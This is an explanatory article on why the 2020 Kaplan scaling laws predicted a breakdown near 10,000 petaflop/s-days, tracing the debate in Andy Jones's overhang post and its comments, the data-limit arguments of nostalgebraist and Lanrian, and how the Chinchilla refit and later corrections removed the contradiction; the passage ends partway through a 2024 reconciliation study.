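# Where neural scaling laws were expected to break down, and whether longer context lengths could extend them

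## The limit reported in 2020 and the three explanations offered for it

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's performance to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers train many small networks, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how larger networks that nobody has built yet will perform. The first large study of this kind for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. The fit was good across the range the team measured, but they also calculated that the curves had to fail at or before a training run of roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days.

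Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced later that year, took more than a third of that amount. Developers have since used hundreds of times as much, and their models kept improving. In 2020, it was unclear what the figure meant. It might have been an artefact of the short passages of text used in the experiments, the point at which there is nothing more to learn from text, or a misunderstanding.

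### The quantities in a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0 nats, and one that always gave it 18% would have a loss of 1.7. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because text is not perfectly predictable. For example, a reader who gets as far as "my sister's name is" can only guess the name. The irreducible loss is the part that no increase in model size or data removes, and the rest is the reducible loss.

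The loss falls as three quantities grow. Model size (N) is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Dataset size (D) is the number of distinct tokens in the training text. Training compute (C) is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. It comes to about six per parameter per token, two (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the prediction and about four to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads 23 billion tokens once therefore needs 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. To avoid such large numbers, Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the example needs about 2.4 PF-days.

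Context length is the largest number of tokens a model is trained to process at once. The model cannot use text that comes before those tokens when it makes a prediction. Kaplan and colleagues used a context length of 1,024 tokens in nearly all their runs, or about 730 words at their dataset's 1.4 tokens per word.

Their central finding was that the loss follows a power law in N, in D and in C, as long as neither of the other two is holding the model back. For parameters the formula is

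L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

The constant N_c depends on how one cuts text into tokens and has no deeper significance. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls as the model grows. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, whether the model starts with one million parameters or one billion. Two doublings would take a model from 3.0 nats to 2.85, then to about 2.7. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, would multiply the loss by 0.59. For compute, divided as well as possible between model size and training time, the exponent is only 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89.

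A power law of this kind is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so if it is extended far enough, it falls below any irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, which covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but they accepted that the trends had to level off eventually. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 PF-days of compute, with a model of about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens of data and a loss of about 1.7 nats. The estimate is the point where two of their fitted curves cross, beyond which the curves contradict each other. It requires extrapolating to a model nearly 700 times larger than any they trained, and they warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

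### An obstacle on a list

In July 2020 the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones argued in a LessWrong post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, that companies could train a model far larger than GPT-3 almost immediately. By "overhang" he meant a period in which people already have the means to build a transformative AI system but have not noticed. He based his argument mostly on budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computation and perhaps another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and a similar sum on capital equipment. Jones considered a billion dollars for a model 100 times larger "entirely plausible" and thought existing technology investment might stretch to a model 1,000 times larger.

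Jones then listed possible obstacles, most of which concerned supply or profit: too few chips, too little text, networks too slow to join half a million processors, and competition that would drive down the return. "Scaling law breakdown" was a different kind of obstacle, because it meant a company could buy everything it needed and still get little for it. Jones cited the figure of 10,000 PF-days from Kaplan and colleagues and remarked that it fell far short of what the available money could buy. He put the cost of computation at about $1,000 per PF-day on the hardware assumed in the GPT-3 estimate, with a lower bound of $25 on the cheapest suitable chips. At those prices, a run at the limit would cost between $250,000 and $10 million, so if the limit was real, money was already no longer the constraint.

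Jones was unsure how to explain the limit, which he discussed in three sentences of his post. He suggested it might have arisen because the experiments used sequences of only 1,024 tokens, in which case scaling might continue further with longer sequences, but he added, "More likely I'm misunderstanding something".

The other explanation comes from the paper itself, where Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at the crossing point may have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text. The 1.7 nats would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of text, meaning the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor, and no larger model would get below it. Jones's post leaves this possibility out, but it came up in the comments.

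### The exchange in the comments

One reader of Jones's post asked whether GPT-3 was already close to the limit. The reader converted an outside estimate of GPT-3's training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, to about 3,600 PF-days and compared it with the limit of 10,000 PF-days. On this reading, it was still possible to train a much larger GPT, but the supply of data would hold it back.

Jones replied that he found it strange so few people had noticed. To him, the breakdown seemed to imply that this architecture had little further to go. He could not tell whether the cause was "the information content of language itself" or the information content of 1,024-token strings, which would be easier to get around. He leaned towards the short strings. He was uneasy that nobody else, including the paper's authors, had said so, but he had grown somewhat more confident after a few days without a correction.

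An omission is weak evidence, and another commenter soon pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues had discussed context in an appendix. They broke the loss down by token position and found that, for a model of fixed size, it falls as a power law from the start of the 1,024-token window to the end. The commenter had thought the appendix showed that later tokens are harder to predict, but Jones rechecked the graphs and concluded that they get easier, as the paper's text says. If prediction is still improving at the thousandth token, a 2,000-token window should lower the average loss. Kaplan and colleagues hinted at this but did not connect it with the 10,000 PF-days.

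A longer context could lower the loss without moving the limit. The limit is where two curves cross, so a change that lowered both by the same proportion would leave the crossing at the same amount of compute. For Jones's suggestion to work, longer sequences would have to change the slopes or lower one curve more than the other. Nobody in the thread had measured whether they do either.

Another commenter was more optimistic, writing that the crossing was only vaguely known and could lie anywhere from 10^4 to 10^6 PF-days. The commenter added that GPT-3 was still on the trend, and that its context of 2,048 tokens, double that of the earlier experiments, had probably pushed the crossing further out. Both ends of the commenter's range are ten times higher than the paper's, which runs from 10^3 to 10^5. GPT-3's results are also weak evidence about context length, because at 3,600 PF-days it had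 not reached the central estimate and would be expected to follow the curve whatever its context. Showing that a longer context helped would require comparing two models that differ only in context length.

The thread also included an informal benchmark of XLNet, an older model that can carry information beyond its context window. XLNet, with only 0.4 billion parameters, had reportedly matched a 5-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on one task. The result is suggestive, but it covers a single task, and the two designs differ in more than their memory.

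The argument about data held up better in the short term. OpenAI's second paper on scaling gave a new account of the contradiction. As the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in *the scaling inconsistency*, the trend would soon switch to one in which dataset size, rather than model size, determined the rate of improvement. Other researchers later refitted the laws, and the contradiction in its original form disappeared.

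The rush to build was slower than Jones had feared. Nine months after his post, he called it "shrill" and thought a 100-fold increase within 18 months of its publication was very unlikely. He explained that persuading the people who held the budgets had turned out to be much harder than he expected. Since that reason is unrelated to scaling laws, the delay isn't evidence for or against the limit.

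### How far past the limit training has gone

The limit is 8.64 × 10^23 FLOP (10,000 × 8.64 × 10^19). Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. The table compares these estimates with the range that Kaplan and colleagues allowed and the scale-up that Jones had in mind.

| Training run or threshold | PF-days | FLOP | Multiple of the central limit |
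|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, low end of the range | 1,000 | 8.64 × 10^22 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 3,600 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 0.36 |
| Limit, central estimate | 10,000 | 8.64 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Limit, high end of the range | 100,000 | 8.64 × 10^24 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 230,000 | 2 × 10^25 | 23 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 360,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 36 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.6 million | 3.1 × 10^26 | 360 |
| Grok 4 | 5.8 million | 5 × 10^26 | 580 |

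The forecast was wrong even allowing for its stated uncertainty. GPT-4 lies above the high end of the range by a factor of more than two, and Grok 4 by a factor of nearly 60.

### Three things "breakdown" can mean

People in the 2020 discussion used "breakdown" for at least three different events, so whether the forecast was wrong depends on which event one thinks it predicted.

The mildest explanation is that the fitted formula stops predicting the loss of the next model. When Kaplan and colleagues gave the obvious interpretation of their crossing point, they claimed only this. It need not be bad news for anyone training models, since a formula can also fail because someone fitted the wrong exponent, and the true loss may be lower than predicted.

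Under the conjecture about exhausted language, the loss stops falling. This is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from the crossing of the curves. By the paper's exponents, a run short of data would still improve beyond the crossing, but much more slowly. Ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 7%, compared with 11% on the original trend, and an 11% cut would take about 46 times the compute.

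Finally, further training may stop being worth its cost. Whether it does depends on prices and on what people will pay for a better model, as well as on the scaling law. Training can stop being worthwhile even while the law holds perfectly. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million-fold, and at some point a sensible investor would stop paying for more. Training can also remain worthwhile when the curve is nearly flat. Kaplan and colleagues noted that close to the floor even a small drop in loss might bring a large gain in quality, and that smooth progress in the loss can hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Jones thought the question that mattered was whether further training would be worth its cost. If a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 was plainly better than people at a wide range of paid work, he expected the market to fund the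 next one. If it was not, he expected progress to fall back to the pace of ordinary improvements in hardware.

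## How two fitted curves came to contradict each other

The limit of 10,000 PF-days comes from comparing two curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to separate experiments. One gives the loss expected from a given amount of training compute, and the other gives the loss expected from a given amount of text. The curves agree across the range of the experiments, but far enough beyond it, the compute curve falls below the lowest loss possible with the amount of text a training run of that size would read.

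### The two curves and the link between them

The compute curve is

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050,

with C in PF-days. It assumes that the developer picks the best model size for the budget and never runs out of text. Strictly, C is the minimum compute, which a run achieves only if it corrects the model's parameters after every small batch of tokens. Training that way is slow, and the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommended as a compromise takes about twice the compute. This is a small correction next to the others below.

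The data curve is

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095,

with D in tokens. To fit it, they took a single model design with about 0.7 billion parameters and trained it on portions of their text collection, the largest of them about 23 billion tokens. Each run could go over its text repeatedly, and it ended when the loss on separate test text stopped falling. The curve therefore approximates the best result that any amount of training can get from D tokens.

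To compare the curves, one also needs to know how much text a run of a given size would read. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of ten times the compute was to make the model about five times larger and the text only about twice as long. Larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so it pays to spend on size. It also pays to stop early, when the loss is still about 10% above the value the model would eventually reach. Compared with the usual practice of training to within about 2% of that value, stopping early reaches the same loss with 65% less compute, using a model 2.7 times larger and far fewer updates. If the run reads every token once, the amount of text is

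D = 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26.

Substituting this into the data curve makes the lowest possible loss fall as C^−0.025, since 0.095 × 0.26 is about 0.025 (the paper rounds it to 0.03). The compute curve's exponent is 0.050, twice as large. Both curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes, and the compute curve starts higher and falls more steeply, so they must meet. The table shows both curves from 1 PF-day upwards.

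| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens read once | Loss from the compute curve | Lowest loss from the data curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 110,000 | 0.8 trillion | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the compute curve predicts a loss of 1.33 nats, but the data curve gives 1.41 as the lowest loss possible with that run's text. Training on the same text again would not help, because the data curve already includes as much repetition as is useful.

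Kaplan and colleagues also found the contradiction by considering overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. By their estimate, a model with N parameters needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to avoid it. When compute grows tenfold, compute-efficient training makes the model five times larger and the text 1.8 times longer, but avoiding overfitting would take about 3.5 times as much text. A model with 10^12 parameters would need 3.8 trillion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have needed about a trillion, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion. Kaplan and colleagues found it strange that compute-efficient training would eventually lead to overfitting even if the model never saw the same token twice.

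### Where the curves cross

At 1 PF-day the compute curve is 34% above the data curve, and each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the ratio between them by about 6%. Closing the gap takes about five tenfold increases. More exactly, the crossing is at

C* = (2.658 / 1.983)^(1 / (0.050 − 0.0247)) ≈ 1.1 × 10^5 PF-days,

where the loss is 1.49 nats. The paper gives about 10^4 PF-days and 1.7 nats, so the constants in its main text put the limit ten times further away than the limit it announces.

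Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of text assumed. An appendix to the same paper gives D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27, which is half as many tokens at 1 PF-day. With this formula, the curves cross at 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days and 1.67 nats, for a model of about 1.2 × 10^12 parameters. These are all close to the published values, but the formula gives only a quarter of the published 10^12 tokens.

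Because the lines are nearly parallel, halving the text can move the crossing a long way, and small changes in slope matter just as much. Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent of the compute curve directly and also derived it from the shape of their learning curves, which show how the loss falls during training. They reported the derived value as 0.054 in the main text and 0.052 in the appendix. If the loss at 1 PF-day stays fixed and the exponent rises from 0.050 to 0.054, the crossing moves from 1.1 × 10^5 to 2.2 × 10^4 PF-days.

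The data curve is uncertain too, because it comes from one 0.7-billion-parameter model, and a larger model might have learned more from the same text. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint formula to runs in which both model size and data varied. For a model of unlimited size, this formula becomes L(D) = (1.8 × 10^13 / D)^0.103. On their full collection of text, it predicts a loss of 1.99 nats, compared with 2.09 from the data curve. The joint formula is arguably the better guide to how low the loss can go with a given amount of text, and using it moves the crossing out to 3.3 million PF-days, close to the 1,000-fold enlargement of GPT-3 that Jones had in mind.

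| Constants used | Crossing (PF-days) | Loss at the crossing (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix rule for text, compute exponent 0.054 | 3.0 × 10^3 | 1.72 |
| Published estimate | about 10^4 | about 1.7 |
| Appendix rule for text, compute exponent 0.050 | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.67 |
| Main-text rule, compute exponent 0.054 | 2.2 × 10^4 | 1.55 |
| Main-text rule, compute exponent 0.050 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 1.49 |
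| Main-text rule, compute exponent 0.050, data curve from the joint fit | 3.3 × 10^6 | 1.26 |

The paper's stated margin of error, a factor of ten either way, was too small, because constants from the same paper give crossing points about a thousandfold apart. A reader in 2020 could have concluded that the curves must fail somewhere, but had much less reason to expect the failure at 10,000 PF-days.

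Lowering the data curve by 6%, while leaving the compute curve unchanged, would push the crossing out tenfold. The longer sequences Jones suggested could therefore extend the limit even with a small effect, provided they lowered the data curve more than the compute curve. If they lowered the compute curve more, the crossing would come sooner.

### The conjecture about the entropy of language

Kaplan and colleagues' conjecture that a model at the crossing has learned all it can from text rests only on the observation that a larger model would need a quite different amount of text relative to its size. If they were right, the real curve would level off at or before 1.7 nats.

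The derivation does not require this, since the data curve has no floor. The value of 1.7 nats is also at least as uncertain as the location of the crossing. The estimates in the table range from 1.26 to 1.72 nats, equivalent to choosing among 3.5 to 5.6 equally likely tokens.

There is a more direct way to estimate a floor, which is to find a curve that visibly bends towards one. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, did this for models that generate small images. They fitted a constant plus a power law, and the constant is the irreducible loss. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, the trend with data gave a floor of 599 nats per image and the trend with compute gave 602. Two separate trends agreeing to within 1% is good evidence that the floor is real. The language curves had no such bend, and the team wrote that even the largest language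 models did not yet give a meaningful estimate of the entropy. Nine months after the conjecture, then, a paper that shared two of its lead researchers treated the number as unknown. (Later estimates use other methods.)

Kaplan and colleagues addressed the worry that the loss might reach its floor before the curves cross by imagining noise added to the training text. Suppose every 1,024-token passage ends with ten extra random tokens. No model can do better on a random token than to give all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, for a loss of 10.8 nats. The average loss then rises by a little under 0.1 nats, whatever the model. Both curves move up by nearly the same amount, so they still cross at the same compute, model size and dataset size, but at a higher loss. With enough noise, the curves would look almost flat long before they met, yet the crossing would still mark a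 change in how the reducible loss behaves.

This is a good reason to take the crossing seriously even if the loss levels off early, but it is also a reason to doubt that the loss at the crossing is the entropy of language. Real text already contains unpredictable tokens, such as the name of somebody's sister. If these tokens add the same constant to both curves, the loss at the crossing is that constant plus some loss that a model could still reduce by learning more, because a power law never reaches zero.

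### Larger models learn more from each token

In the same paper, from October 2020, Henighan and colleagues returned to the contradiction. They studied it mainly in models of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 images, and expected the same pattern in the other kinds of data they had covered, including text. If the contradiction appears in images too, it is not peculiar to language, which makes the conjecture about exhausted language less plausible.

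They pointed out that the contradiction depends on three fitted trends: the compute curve, the data curve, and the rule for the best model size, which determines how much text a run reads. At least one has to fail at or before the crossing. They showed how sensitive the crossing is to the model-size rule by changing its exponent by 5% either way. For the main-text language constants, the same change moves the crossing anywhere from about 26,000 to 670,000 PF-days. (Later researchers would change this rule by much more than 5%.)

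Their explanation starts with a model's first pass through its training text. At each point in that pass, the model's loss cannot be lower than the data curve's value for the number of tokens read so far. Henighan and colleagues plotted the loss of models of many sizes as they trained and drew the data curve underneath. The small models stayed well above it. The larger the model, the closer its curve came, so larger models were learning a greater share of what could be learned from each token the first time they saw it.

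That share cannot go above 100%. Small models miss most of what is in the text, so the compute curve is steep because enlarging them brings quick gains. As models grow, there is less left to recover. Eventually a second reading of the text adds nothing, and the compute curve has to bend and follow the data curve. After that, the loss falls only as fast as new text allows. Henighan and colleagues called this a plausible hypothesis and left testing it to future work.

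On this account, the limit comes from the dataset, not from language itself. A model may have learned everything it can from 300 billion tokens and still have a loss far above the entropy of text, because it would learn more from another 300 billion.

Henighan and colleagues also compared the learning curves of the GPT-3 models with the language data curve. GPT-3 came closest, but how close depends on which data curve is used. The compute trend fitted to the GPT-3 runs gives a loss of about 1.73 nats at GPT-3's 3,600 PF-days. For its 300 billion training tokens, the original data curve gives 1.64 nats and the joint formula gives 1.52. GPT-3's loss was therefore either 6% or 14% above the lowest predicted for that much text. A 6% gap suggests that a larger model would have helped little, while a 14% gap leaves considerable room for improvement.

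The GPT-3 models used a context of 2,048 tokens, twice the 1,024 used in the experiments behind the data curve, and were trained on slightly different text. Henighan and colleagues estimated that the two differences together changed the loss by less than about 2%. If a full 2% change came from context and affected only the data curve, the compute at the crossing would slightly more than double. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that doubling the context was not enough to remove the limit.

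### The forecast that text would run short

The blogger nostalgebraist explained the new account by comparing training text to a quarry and a model to a machine that digs out what is there. A larger model is a better machine. While the machine leaves most of the stone behind, improving it is a more efficient way to get more out than running it for longer. Once it gets nearly everything out, the only way to get more is to find a bigger quarry.

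The post connected this with the rule of stopping training 10% above the final loss. It argued that a sufficiently efficient model would already be closer than that after reading its text once, so nobody could follow the rule any longer. This step is less rigorous than the rest of the argument, because Kaplan and colleagues measured the 10% from the loss a model would reach with unlimited text. A developer could therefore still follow the rule by stopping partway through the text. The main point still holds, because no run can reach a lower loss than the data curve allows.

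From the chart of GPT-3's learning curves, nostalgebraist concluded that the model had more or less reached this stage, but added that this did not refute the general idea that scale brings progress. Text seemed scarce, however. GPT-3 had processed 300 billion tokens, about 238 billion of them distinct, and nostalgebraist put all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion. If the argument was right, "which it may not be", scaling on text alone would not stay productive much past GPT-3, and a smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from images or other data as well.

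So the forecast held only if GPT-3 was close to the data curve and new text was hard to find. The gap of 6% to 14% already makes the first condition doubtful. The pseudonymous forecaster Lanrian (2020) gave another reason in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Lanrian calculated that GPT-3 had used about six times the compute that a model able to learn everything in one reading would have needed for the same loss, and took this to mean that GPT-3 was still too small to get the full benefit of its text in one pass.

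The replies to nostalgebraist's post were mostly about the supply of text. One commenter accepted the argument and asked whether developers could get more from their existing text by using a small model to discard passages that were too easy to predict. Nostalgebraist answered that this helps only developers with more text than a training run can use, and doubted that anyone could assemble a collection ten or a hundred times larger that was as varied as the web. Newer collections were adding large amounts of specialised material such as computer code, which nostalgebraist expected to help only with code. The commenter expected a model to learn general skills from GitHub, the main public store of code, because it also contains bug reports, arguments and political organising from millions of people. They did not settle the matter, and neither had experimental evidence.

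Even if both premises were true, "not much past GPT-3" was too pessimistic. Under the joint formula, ten times as much text would lower the data curve by 21%, about the same as the drop in loss from a model of GPT-2's size, at 2.2 nats, to GPT-3. The model would have to grow about 23-fold to make use of the text, and total compute would rise more than 200-fold. But nostalgebraist thought there was room for somewhat more text, though not for many further factors of ten, and one factor of ten would have been enough for another drop of that size.

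Lanrian worked out what scaling would look like after the change. Reading every token once takes 6 × N × D operations, so the joint formula gives the combination of N and D that reaches any given loss with the least compute. The compute curve eventually predicts reaching a loss with less compute than this minimum, at around a trillion parameters by Lanrian's estimate. This derivation reaches the same contradiction without the rule for the best model size, so an error in that rule alone cannot explain it.

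Past that point, Lanrian assumed that developers would keep scaling with the most compute-efficient combination of model size and text. Under the joint formula's exponents, the loss then falls as C^−0.044, so ten times the compute would cut it by about 10%, compared with 11% on the original curve. A developer who added text only at the old rate would cut it by about 6%, or 7% using the paper's rounded exponent of 0.03. If enough text exists, the predicted breakdown is therefore only a slight change of slope. Lanrian acknowledged that something unforeseen might happen where the extrapolations begin to disagree, but extended the forecasts well beyond that point.

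Several readers of nostalgebraist's post wondered whether the data curve was fixed. One objected that learning everything in a finite dataset is not the same as reaching the entropy of language, a distinction the original conjecture had missed. Another thought the curve might flatten because most text repeats what a model has already learned, while some ideas appear too rarely to learn. This reader gave the example of GPT-3 failing to give the direction of a mountain to the left of someone facing north. A later commenter reported that a newer version answered correctly, so the failure was not permanent.

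One reader listed larger models as the first way to get more from each token but noted that this has a ceiling. The reader then returned to context length, suggesting "context window increase?" as a possible way past the ceiling, and got no reply.

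## Why the contradiction disappeared when the laws were refitted

The contradiction depended on a rule that ten times the compute should go toward a model about five times larger and only about twice as much training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind measured the best split again and found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should grow roughly 3.2 times. With text growing that quickly, the data curve falls almost as fast as the compute curve, and the two no longer meet at any scale that anyone could reach.

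### Three measurements of the best split

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data.

One method was to compare learning curves. They trained each size of model for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to those runs gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

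They also fixed the compute in advance, at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes and gave the smaller ones more text, so that every run used the same compute. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models cannot learn much from their text and very large ones are trained on too little. The best sizes at the nine budgets gave N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51.

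Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. On a fixed compute budget of C = 6ND, making the model 1% larger means training on 1% less text. The size term then shrinks by α% and the text term grows by β%, so loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). The team's published constants give exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for text.

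Kaplan and colleagues had reported exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for training data. Hoffmann's team repeated the fixed-budget experiment on web pages and on computer code and got exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53, so the choice of text does not explain the difference.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind already had a large model for comparison, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training it took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6,700 PF-days. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that compute budget. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

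Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and on 62 varied tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a public text collection. That last comparison is less reliable because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data is more likely to have included the test passages.

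The comparison has other weaknesses. The two models also differed in tokenizer, text mix and optimizer, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no other runs at that scale. In a smaller, better-controlled test at 10^21 FLOP, they trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters, as their own rule recommended, and one of 4.7 billion, as the 2020 rule recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

Chinchilla's compute budget was two-thirds of the supposed limit. If language models had been close to extracting all the information in text at that scale, using the same compute to train a smaller model on more text should have made little difference.

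### The corrected constants

The formula from the third method had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their constants differ noticeably from DeepMind's.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 (standard error) |
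|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The 2022 paper rounded β to 0.28 in its main text, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

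The corrections change the recommended split of compute between model size and training data. The 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind's other two methods supported about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. The corrected constants also give about 20, so all three methods now agree.

They also show where a model's remaining loss comes from. The table applies the corrected formula to three models. The losses are predictions for models of those sizes trained on DeepMind's text, and they can't be compared with losses measured on OpenAI's.

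| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher had 60% more parameters than GPT-3, but by this formula the extra parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.01 nats. Both models were trained on too little text for their size. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher and was trained on more text, with nearly the same compute. The smaller size raised the loss, but the extra text lowered it by more, so Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 14% lower than Gopher's.

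### Why the curves no longer cross

The lowest loss possible with D tokens falls as D^−0.095 on Kaplan and colleagues' data curve. The faster the text grows with compute, the faster this loss falls. The next table uses their main-text constants, including 40 billion tokens at 1 PF-day, and varies only how fast the text grows.

| Growth of text | Data curve falls as | Crossing with the compute curve (C^−0.050) |
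|---|---|---|
| C^0.26, the 2020 rule for efficient training | C^−0.025 | 1.1 × 10^5 PF-days |
| C^0.50, the 2022 rule | C^−0.0475 | about 10^51 PF-days |
| C^0.54, the 2020 rule for avoiding overfitting | C^−0.051 | never |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a 1 PF-day run would use only 17 billion tokens. Starting from that figure lowers the middle crossing to about 10^37 PF-days, which makes no practical difference.

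The exponent in the last row comes from an estimate in the 2020 paper, and it is close to what DeepMind later measured for the best split of compute between model size and data. Kaplan's team took the mismatch between their two rules as a sign that the trends would fail, but they could also have concluded from it that efficient runs should use more text.

Jones suspected that he was misunderstanding something, and he was partly right, because he had combined two incompatible rules for how the amount of training text grows with compute. To estimate how much text a much larger GPT-3 would need, he assumed that the dataset grows with the square root of compute, so 1,000 times the compute would require about 32 times as much text. But the limit he cited was based on growth of C^0.26, where C is compute, which gives only six times as much. If he had used the square-root rule for the limit too,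 the crossing he was worried about would have disappeared.

Changing the rule for text does not repair the 2020 laws, however, because the compute curve had to change as well. If text grows faster on the same budget, the model has to grow more slowly, as C^0.50 instead of C^0.73. Kaplan's parameter curve, with its exponent of 0.076, then falls only as C^−0.038. If the model starts at the 1.3 billion parameters that the 2020 paper recommends for 1 PF-day, the compute curve would drop below the parameter curve at about 60,000 PF-days. The contradiction would move from text to model size. This fits Lanrian's finding that the conflict appears even without a rule for the best model size.

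The Chinchilla formula has no separately fitted compute curve. The best loss for a budget is the lowest value of L(N, D) that the budget allows. Because the model-size term is always positive, that value lies above E + B/D^β, the lowest loss possible with the run's training text, so the two curves cannot cross, whatever the constants are. The formula's fit to the training runs and Chinchilla's success are evidence that it is true, but the absence of a contradiction is not, because it follows from the algebra alone.

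Under the corrected constants, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, or by about 34% for each tenfold increase in compute. The total loss falls much more slowly because it includes E, which stays constant. At about 1.4 PF-days, within the range of the 2020 experiments, it falls as C^−0.050, matching the rate Kaplan's team measured. By 10,000 PF-days, it falls only as C^−0.013. The straight line therefore described one stretch of a curve well. The 2020 paper was right that the line could not continue, but under the refitted law the curve bends gradually, starting long before 10,000 PF-days, with no abrupt change at that point.

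The sharpness of the bend is still uncertain. The trend through OpenAI's GPT-3 runs was nearly straight even at 3,600 PF-days, where it reached about 1.73 nats, below the corrected value of E. The constants were fitted to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, and evidently can't be applied unchanged to other models.

### What went wrong in 2020

DeepMind's own explanation was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their models, and took losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. Those losses are higher than they would be if the schedule had been planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look worse and contributed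 to the wrong split. They showed that a schedule more than 25% too long noticeably raises the loss, but did not test whether it changes the best split.

Two studies in 2024 tested this, and both found other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to how the 2020 paper counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in a model's vocabulary, because doing so gave cleaner trends. The table is a small share of a large model's parameters, but it can be most of a small model's.

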